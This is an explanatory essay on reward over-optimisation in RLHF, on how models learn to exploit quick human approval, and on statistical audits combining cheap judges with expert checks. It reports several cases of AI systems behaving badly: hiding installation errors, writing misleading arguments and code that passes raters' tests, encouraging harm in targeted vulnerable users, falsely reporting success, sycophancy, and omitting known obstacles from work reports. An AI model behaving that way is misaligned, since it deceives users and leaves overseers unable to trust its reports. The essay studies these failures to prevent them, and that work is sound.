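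This resembles the best-of-100 example. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* replies, and the best of that many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. If the gain were proportional to √(ln *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but returns diminish quickly under both. This is encouraging for a developer who can obtain only a few hundred long inspections, provided they don't optimise the policy further than those inspections can support. But the experiment selected and reweighted replies without training a policy, so it doesn't show how well the rule holds under reinforcement learning.

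### Penalising distance from the starting policy

The usual precaution in RLHF is to maximise the predicted reward minus λ × KL, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps the policy's replies similar to those the reward model learned from, where its errors should be smaller.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. Policies at the same KL had the same gold score with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A penalty discourages useful and harmful changes alike. If the starting robot never lifts rugs, the penalty discourages it from both cleaning under them and hiding dirt there. Raychev and colleagues found that the weakest penalty they tried gave the highest gold rating, so a stronger one would have lost real improvement.

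With heavy-tailed errors, the penalty may not restrain the policy at all. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policy can then reach any predicted reward while its KL stays arbitrarily close to zero. It behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces a reply with an enormous error. In the earlier example, one error in 10,000 exceeds 100. If the same pattern continues for larger errors, a policy could raise its average predicted reward by 10 by scoring over 1,000 on 1% of its replies, with a KL of about 0.08 nats. It could get the same increase by scoring over 1,000,000 on one reply in 100,000, with a KL of only about 0.00015 nats.

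Existing reward models don't seem to be this bad. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open ones looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of replies would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that the replies with the most inflated scores also tend to be bad. Setting an upper limit on the reward would prevent the extreme case, but it would also hide real differences where large values matter, as in a trading agent's profits.

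### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust replies on which they disagree. Suppose three models score one reply 3, 3 and 3, and another 9, 2 and 1. The second has the higher average, 4 against 3, but a developer who ranks replies by their lowest score would choose the first. A less pessimistic method is to subtract a measure of the disagreement from the average.

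*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that both kinds of pessimism prevented over-optimisation when choosing the best of *n* replies. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preferences rather than a gold model's, were less optimistic. Ensembles worked better if their members had different pretraining. Summaries that such an ensemble chose from several candidates beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, against 87% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85% for a single model. But an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. In one experiment, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the policy's replies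 were lists. Another policy, trained to write accurate summaries, learned to leave out numbers, since a summary without numbers has fewer chances to be wrong.

Pessimism can also make results worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded their policy with the lower of two reward models' scores, its replies beat the starting policy's in 61% of comparisons, down from 67% with one reward model. The replies also grew much longer.

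In the robot example, five reward models trained on first impressions would probably all give a high score to a room with a mess under the rug. Their scores might also differ for a good cleaning method that wasn't in their training data, and a pessimistic score would then discourage the robot from using it.

### Fresh labels on the new policy's outputs

The developer can also collect new judgements of the policy's current behaviour, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. If the robot has started using solvent in every room, the next batch of labels will include many rooms where it used solvent, so the reward model can learn what happens to the varnish. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of training into *k* such rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the gold score. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from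 two to four. New labels would not recover the loss from ordinary random error.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small models. A gold model supplied labels for 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the gold model's score eventually fell below its starting value. By the fourth, it stayed positive even when the policy had moved as far as in the first. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

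The two most important choices were to train the reward model on labels from every round, which worked better than using only the latest ones, and to restart each round from the original policy. Restarting was safer because a badly over-optimised policy often failed to recover even with a better reward model, but it discards whatever the policy had learned.

All these experiments treat the gold model's labels as correct. But people giving quick judgements can be misled, and they would repeat their mistakes if asked again.

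Slow judgements would avoid many of those mistakes, but judging a room takes three hours, so comparing two takes six. A round of 1,000 comparisons would take 6,000 hours and cost $516,000 at Mercor's rate, and four rounds would cost about $2.1 million.

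## What AI models learn when rewarded for quick approval

Most of the experiments on over-optimisation used a large reward model in place of human evaluators. A policy can also exploit what people overlook when they do the scoring themselves, in seconds or minutes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp objects. OpenAI trained the hand with RLHF, repeatedly asking an evaluator which of two short clips came closer to the goal. The hand ended up positioning itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

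The evaluators needed a better view, not necessarily more time, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. More ratings of the same clips would not have helped, because even a reward model that predicted the evaluators perfectly would have rewarded the same trick.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training rewards when raters can't see everything that happened. They assume that a rater forms a belief about the unseen part and tends to prefer whichever episode seems better on that belief. Let *G* be the true reward of an episode and *G*ₒ the reward the rater expects from what is visible. The rater's possible errors are then

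- overestimation: *E*⁺ = max(0, *G*ₒ − *G*)
- underestimation: *E*⁻ = max(0, *G* − *G*ₒ)

so that *G*ₒ = *G* + *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds the policy with the highest average *G*ₒ. If this policy has a higher average *G*ₒ but a lower average *G* than the truly best policy, its average *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must also be higher, so raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the extra overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call it *overjustification* when a policy gives up true reward to stop raters from underestimating it. Their example is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, which leaves the supervisor better informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps. The proof assumes that what raters see depends only on what happened, with no random noise.

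This example adapts one of theirs, with invented numbers. An AI agent is asked to install a program, and the installation fails half the time. Success is worth 10, and failure with a visible error message is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, which makes a failure worth −6 because nobody knows to repair it. It can instead skip the installation, which is worth 0.

The rater reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention the program, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the program. Such a log therefore seems to be worth 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2, which is better than an error message.

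| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, with errors shown | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 | 3 |
| Installs, with errors hidden | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 4.4 |
| Skips the program | 0 | −1.2 |

Training on this rater's judgements favours hiding the errors. A more suspicious rater would prevent this, because showing errors scores higher if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above two-thirds.

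A rater's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the agent can no longer hide errors, and a successful installation leaves no message. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text nobody wants to read, so a success is then worth only 8. If the log has no message, the rater has to guess whether the agent installed the program or skipped it.

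| What the agent does | True average reward | As seen by a rater who thinks silence means success 10% of the time | As seen by a rater who thinks so 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with a detailed log | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Skips the program | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The suspicious rater rewards the needlessly detailed log, and the trusting rater rewards doing nothing. The quiet installation is the best choice, but with these numbers it doesn't score highest at any level of trust.

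A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small experiments with simulated raters. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three, once by luck. In practice, developers would rarely know raters' beliefs so precisely. The ratings also lack some information. A successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can't learn from the ratings whether the user would value those two outcomes differently.

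### Three minutes to check an argument

Lang and colleagues' raters are idealised. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens with real people under time pressure. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks, then had people judge the models' pre- and post-RLHF output on 250 questions.

For the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The raters, 35 native English speakers with relevant experience, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, the model wrote a solution to a difficult problem, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases.

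The researchers used two reward models for reading. One was trained on judgements of similar arguments that people made without a time limit, and the other on public comparisons of chatbots' replies. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

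| | Reading, reward from untimed judgements | Reading, reward from chatbot comparisons | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Change in correctness | Little | Little | Little |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

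In the first column, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time. They were not trying less hard, since those on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

After RLHF, the outputs were harder to fault. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and finish by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The earlier program passed 58%, and its mistake was easy to find.

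Training a model on actual correctness made it more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the misleading mistakes, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But rushed judgements in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model based on untimed judgements produced the largest rise in raters' errors. A reward model can give persuasive mistakes high scores even if the people whose judgements it was trained on took their time.

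The correct answers for the reading task also came from people, three to five per question, who had no time limit. A *slow judgement* would therefore probably have caught many of the mistakes that the raters missed in three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not test how much more time their raters would have needed.

### Behaviour aimed at a few users

A model usually has no information about the hired rater who will judge its reply. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their feedback can learn to treat different users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with users simulated by another language model, which also supplied the feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained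 it on conversations that got especially good or bad feedback.

| Setting | Behaviour that earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error, which the user can't see | To report a false success, or talk the user out of the trip |
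| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | Persuading the user to do it, since the simulated user then enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of this feedback is unrealistic, since many people who seek help with a drug habit would mark down a chatbot that encouraged it. They therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the others appropriate advice. Users' descriptions of themselves contained clues to which group they belonged to, such as signs of gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The model also targeted the 2% when they did not describe themselves as gullible.

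A policy that can tell the two groups apart gets good feedback from both, whereas encouraging drug use with everyone would lose more than it gained, because 98% of users would object. Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing none with a user from the 2%, and the targeted model scored about the same as the original on the usual tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

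Two precautions gave disappointing results. Adding standard safety data, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped falsely reporting success but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

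These experiments show that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit a small group of users, but they don't measure how many real users would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected the problem to arise, and testing it on real people with drug problems would have raised ethical objections.

### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too heavily. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI gave a first explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer one on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

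OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how ChatGPT used memories of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

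Adding a signal can change which reply scores higher even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI did not give the actual weights in either account.

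The update passed most of the checks before release. It generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the model had been trained to improve.

OpenAI also had experts spend time talking to the model. None specifically reported sycophancy, but some worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back the update when the measurements were favourable. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

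The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is good evidence that quick approval can mislead a careful developer, but weaker evidence about the precise cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. OpenAI discovered the fault within three days of launch, so nobody had to wait months for a *delayed judgement*. Warning signs were available before release, but OpenAI gave them too little weight.

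### What OpenAI promised to measure instead

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, it mostly promised changes to how it approves releases. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would also treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B results looked good.

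OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finished what they had come to do, and that it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. It had worked with more than 90 physicians to write custom scoring guides for difficult conversations, such as those with people in distress.

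In its August statement, OpenAI does not explain how it determines whether someone has finished what they came to do, or how much any long-term measure counts in training. The most concrete measure it mentions is return visits, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits take longer to collect than a thumbs-up, but rewarding them may also encourage flattery if people return to a chatbot because it agrees with them.

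### Advice that people rate highly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested both how much people like agreement and how it affects them. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The Decoder describes one case, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish with them, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable.

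In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues then compared agreeable advice with critical advice. In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, GPT-4o, over eight turns. The chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both sets of instructions appear in an earlier version of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

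| Difference after agreeable rather than critical advice | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the advice | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

A chatbot trained on these quality ratings would learn to agree with people, even though agreement made them less inclined to apologise or change their behaviour. Telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence. People also said they were more likely to return to the agreeable chatbot, which supports the concern about counting return visits. The experiments didn't record whether anyone actually returned.

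Participants received the advice and answered the questions in one session, so the study didn't measure whether they later regretted the advice, or whether those who felt less willing to apologise actually failed to. Its closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received agreeable advice apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with three-quarters of those who had received critical advice.

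The experiments also had no neutral advice for comparison (Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement), so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people feel unduly guilty. This possibility matters most for the real conflicts, where nobody else had judged who was at fault. The forum had judged the imagined conflicts, so a greater willingness to apologise in those was more clearly an improvement.

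### Obstacles left out of reports

As AI models take on longer tasks, users increasingly rely on the model's own report of what it did, which gives them the same limited view as the rater with the installation log. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI abandoned plans to release that model in October 2026, partly because it sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. The decision fits the 2025 promise to let behaviour problems block a launch.

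Its successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, came out in November. In a safety report quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that they performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

Lang and colleagues' theory would predict this if raters preferred reports without bad news and couldn't see the obstacles. But human approval may not have been the cause, since an automated grader that read only the final report could reward the same omission.

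### Where quick approval is good enough

Quick feedback remains popular because it takes little time to collect and is often right. The project that produced the deceptive robot hand also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. An evaluator made these in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions across a range of Atari games and simulated movement tasks. Learning from people sometimes worked better than using the game's own score.

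In most of these tasks, a person could see success or failure on the screen within seconds. For example, a person can judge a simulated backflip by how it looks, because wear on the joints doesn't matter in the simulation. The evidence is much weaker for tasks with hidden steps, specialised content or delayed consequences. The misleading arguments and false booking reports arose in tasks of this kind.

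Disapproval may also be more reliable than approval. OpenAI still considered the thumbs data useful after withdrawing its update, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up may mean only that the user hasn't noticed a fault. Suppose 20 of 100 replies contain a serious fault, and users notice it in ten of them. If they give those ten a thumbs-down and the rest a thumbs-up, every thumbs-down is correct, but ten of the 90 thumbs-up ratings are wrong.

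Training that corrected the ten noticed faults would halve the number of faulty replies, which is a large gain for such quick feedback. Every reply would then get a thumbs-up, so the ratings would contain no information about the ten remaining faults. Hiding a fault also turns a thumbs-down into a thumbs-up, just as correcting it does. If hiding is easier to learn, training could raise approval from 90% to 100% and leave all 20 faults in place.

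## Correcting cheap scores with a few expert checks

If training raises approval to 100% but leaves 20 faulty replies in every 100, a developer can discover this by having experts check a random sample. However, checking enough replies is expensive. Suppose the cleaning robot has finished training, and the developer wants to know how well it cleans on average. A language model can cheaply score photographs of 10,000 rooms, but its average may be wrong. Experts can inspect 100 of the rooms for three hours each, but such a small sample gives an imprecise average. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines the two sets of scores. It measures a system that stays the same, which is easier than using expert checks to train one.

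### How the correction works

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its name, though survey statisticians had long used its simplest form, the *difference estimator*. It has three steps:

1. Give every episode a cheap score.
2. Choose some episodes at random and have experts check them.
3. Find the average gap between the cheap scores and the experts' scores on the checked episodes, and subtract it from the average cheap score of the other episodes.

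Suppose the cheap scores average 7.4 out of 10 in the unchecked rooms. In the checked rooms, the cheap scores average 7.6 and the experts' scores average 6.9, so the cheap scores are 0.7 too high. The corrected estimate is 7.4 − 0.7 = 6.7.

A refinement, which Chen, Guo and Li (2026) describe in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, adds a weight λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the cheap scores:

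estimate = *Ȳ* + λ × (*F̄*₀ − *F̄*₁).

*Ȳ* is the experts' average on the *n* checked episodes, *F̄*₁ is the average cheap score on the same episodes, and *F̄*₀ is the average cheap score on the *m* unchecked ones. If λ is 1, the estimate is 6.9 + (7.4 − 7.6) = 6.7, as before. If λ is 0, the cheap scores have no effect and the estimate is 6.9.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples, even if the cheap scores are badly biased. Because the checked episodes are a random sample, *F̄*₀ and *F̄*₁ have the same expected value. Their difference therefore averages zero, so whatever the value of λ, the estimate and *Ȳ* have the same expected value, the true average. If the cheap scores were all two points higher, both of their averages would rise by two and the estimate would still be 6.7.

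This argument assumes that nobody has tuned the cheap scorer, or *judge*, on the checked rooms. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against even informal tuning, such as rewording a language model's instructions after seeing where it disagreed with people. The judge would then match the experts better on the checked rooms than on the others, so the correction would be too small.

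The cheap scores are useful because they can reduce the variance of the estimate, which is

Var(*Y*)/*n* + λ² × Var(*F*) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*) − 2λ × Cov(*Y*, *F*)/*n*.

The term Var(*Y*)/*n* is the variance from expert checks alone. The covariance term reduces it if rooms with high cheap scores also tend to get high expert scores. When λ is 1, the whole formula simplifies to Var(*F*)/*m* + Var(*Y* − *F*)/*n*. With thousands of unchecked rooms, the part divided by *m* is tiny, so the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the judge's errors. If these vary less than the rooms themselves, a few checks are enough to estimate their average well. The variance is lowest when

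λ = Cov(*Y*, *F*) / [(1 + *n*/*m*) × Var(*F*)],

which is zero for a judge whose scores are unrelated to the experts'.

Suppose experts check 100 of the 10,000 rooms and their scores have a standard deviation of 2. The judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the scores it gives, so the judge's scores have a variance of 4 − 1 = 3. The expert checks alone estimate the average score with a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.20. Adding the judge's scores for the other 9,900 rooms reduces this to √(3/9,900 + 1/100), or about 0.10. The best λ here is 0.99, so using 1 makes almost no difference. Without the judge's scores, the developer would need about 388 expert checks for the same precision. At three hours a check and Mercor's rate, 388 checks would cost about $100,000, while 100 would cost $25,800.

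### What a cheap judge is worth

With the best λ, the gain depends on the share of episodes checked and on the correlation ρ between cheap and expert scores. If experts check *n* of *N* episodes, their checks are worth

*n* / [1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*)]

checks without a judge. The table applies this to 100 checks out of 10,000 episodes.

| Squared correlation (ρ²) | What 100 checks are worth |
|---|---|
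| 0.04 | 104 |
| 0.2 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 166 |
| 0.6 | 246 |
| 0.75 | 388 |
| 0.9 | 917 |

Arawjo ran simulations to see how much of this gain remains in small samples. At a squared correlation of 0.4, each expert check was as useful as 1.57 checks without a judge on average, and 1.36 in the least favourable setting. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to aim for at least 0.4, which gives about 1.5 times the effective sample, and not to use a judge below 0.2, where the gain can be as small as 6%. One platform's predictions of survey answers, with a squared correlation of only 0.04, would fall below that minimum. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert labels for each system, because the correction can do more harm than good with very few.

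A judge can agree with experts most of the time without reducing the number of expert checks needed. Suppose 90% of rooms are clean and the judge passes a random 90% of rooms. It agrees with the experts on 82% of rooms (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and passes the correct share. But its correlation with the experts is zero, so the developer would need as many expert checks to confirm that share as to measure it directly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this can happen at any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%.

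High agreement with human scores can also hide a bias that changes the result of a comparison. In a simulated example from Arawjo, a student changes an AI tool's instructions to make its feedback plainer and shorter. A language model that is biased towards long answers then scores 60 pieces of feedback from each version. It rates the new version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, which looks like a tie. The model's agreement with human scores is 0.83, where 1 is perfect, so the student has little reason to doubt the result. But when the scores are corrected using 15 random human-scored cases per version, the new version is an estimated 1.43 points better, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true gain in the simulation was 1.5.

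When a developer compares two systems on the same tasks, the number of expert checks a judge saves depends on how well its *differences* in score between the systems correlate with the experts'. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show this for machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* Suppose two robots clean the same rooms. A judge's scores might correlate well with the experts' for each robot because both rate storerooms as dirtier than meeting rooms, without showing which robot did better in a particular storeroom. The judge would then save few checks in the comparison. If unchecked cases greatly outnumber checked ones, the fraction of checks saved is roughly the squared correlation between the differences. Even a negative correlation helps, because λ can be negative.

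### A judge no better than the system

Expert checks are often most needed for a new system that may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge's scores can then reduce the number of expert checks needed by at most half, however many episodes the judge scores. The proof covers pass-or-fail scores and episodes chosen uniformly at random, and it assumes that the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the system succeeds. Under these conditions, the limit applies to every unbiased way of combining the scores.

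For example, suppose a robot leaves 1,000 of 10,000 rooms faulty, and the judge is wrong about 1,000 rooms. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are false alarms, but it then flags 2,000 rooms, only half of them faulty. The squared correlation between its flags and the actual faults is 0.44, so each check is worth at most 1.8 checks made without the judge. When faults are rarer, the squared correlation is close to the share of faults that the judge flags multiplied by the share of its flags that are right. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are faults, at most half of its flags can be right. The squared correlation then can't exceed about one half, which would double the value of each check.

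Dorner and colleagues tested this on a broad multiple-choice exam and on comparisons between chatbots. With pass-or-fail scores, the best possible gain was often well below a factor of two, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2 7B.

The limit is higher for a more accurate judge. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, prediction-powered inference could make each expert check worth up to eight checks used alone. A judge could plausibly be that accurate when judging is much easier than doing the task, as when it uses a photograph to tell whether a robot emptied a bin. A photograph is less useful for detecting a mess hidden under a rug. The theorem does not cover the earlier example in which 100 checks were worth 388, because the experts in that example gave graded scores.

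Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) got even less encouraging results with a different correction. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, they used human labels only to estimate how often a judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. They had eight models grade one another's answers to a text exam, which gave 56 pairings. The judge would have saved human labels in only six pairings, and in none on an exam with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. This correction has no λ to reduce the influence of a poor judge, so it can be worse than having no judge.

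### Choosing which episodes to check

When rooms are checked at random, experts spend much of their time on rooms whose quality is hardly in doubt. A *stratified* audit groups rooms by cheap score, checks a random sample from each group, and weights each group's average by the group's share of all rooms. Suppose 8,000 rooms have high cheap scores and 2,000 have low ones, and experts check 50 of each. If 48 of the high-scoring rooms and 30 of the low-scoring rooms pass, the estimated pass rate is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 60% = 88.8%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 78%, because low-scoring rooms make up half the checks but only a fifth of all rooms.

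The cheap score only sorts the rooms here, so it doesn't have to be accurate. Choi and colleagues grouped exam answers by the models' stated confidence. Most models were overconfident, but the method estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy with almost no bias. How the checks were divided between groups mattered more. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number, and 2.5 points when each group's share was proportional to its size. The equal split wasted checks on confidence levels that the model rarely gave.

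*Uncertainty-based* auditing means checking more often where the judge is less reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation. Kim calculates how much a developer could save by adjusting for such differences. In one example, the squared correlation between judge and expert scores is 0.8 for half of 1,000 cases and 0.3 for the other half. Checking 33 cases from the first half and 61 from the second gives the same precision as 200 expert scores without a judge. Checking both halves at the same rate would take about 101 checks instead of 94. The largest saving Kim found was 12.9%, when the squared correlations were 0.8 and 0.1. With 0.6 and 0.3, it was barely 2%.

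If some episodes are more likely to get a check than others, the developer has to record each one's probability. Let π*ᵢ* be the probability for episode *i*, and let *Rᵢ* be 1 if the experts checked it and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then the average over all *N* episodes of

*Fᵢ* + (*Rᵢ*/π*ᵢ*) × (*Yᵢ* − *Fᵢ*).

If a room had a 5% chance of being checked, its correction counts 20 times, to represent similar rooms that nobody checked. *Rᵢ*/π*ᵢ* averages 1, so the estimate is unbiased even if the cheap scores are poor. The developer can't calculate these weights if experts pick whichever rooms look interesting. Every room also needs some chance of being checked. If a robot hides dirt well, the judge confidently gives its rooms high scores, and those scores stay uncorrected if experts never check such rooms.

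*Adaptive* auditing changes each case's probability of being checked as results come in. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose one such method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. In their experiments, the method gave every case the same probability until it had 30 human labels. It then used the results to estimate where human scores vary most among cases that look alike to the judges, and checked cases there more often, while keeping a minimum probability for every case. A case's probability can depend on all earlier results but not on its own human label, which has not yet been given.

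Their method also lets the developer watch the results and stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary confidence interval becomes unreliable when used this way, because chance fluctuations influence when the developer stops. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a chosen precision. The best rival, also an active method, needed about 1,100.

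### Simple and elaborate designs compared

An adaptive audit requires more work than a stratified one and may not give a better estimate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared many audit designs on cases that people had already judged. They hid the human judgements, revealed only the ones each design selected, and compared each estimate with the result from all the judgements. The data came from three collections of human preferences and 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence.

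The baseline was a simple stratified audit. It sorts cases into ten groups by cheap score, assigns checks to each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human scores without using the cheap scores to correct that average.

| Change to the simple design | Effect |
|---|---|
| Do not group cases by cheap score | Mean squared error 7% to 62% higher on the preference data |
| Add the best possible fixed linear correction | Mean squared error 1% to 5% lower |
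| Check more where the judge's scores imply more uncertainty | From 50% lower to 72% higher across the 19 systems |
| Use an active method, RobustASI, that chooses individual cases | More accurate for 4 of the 19 systems |
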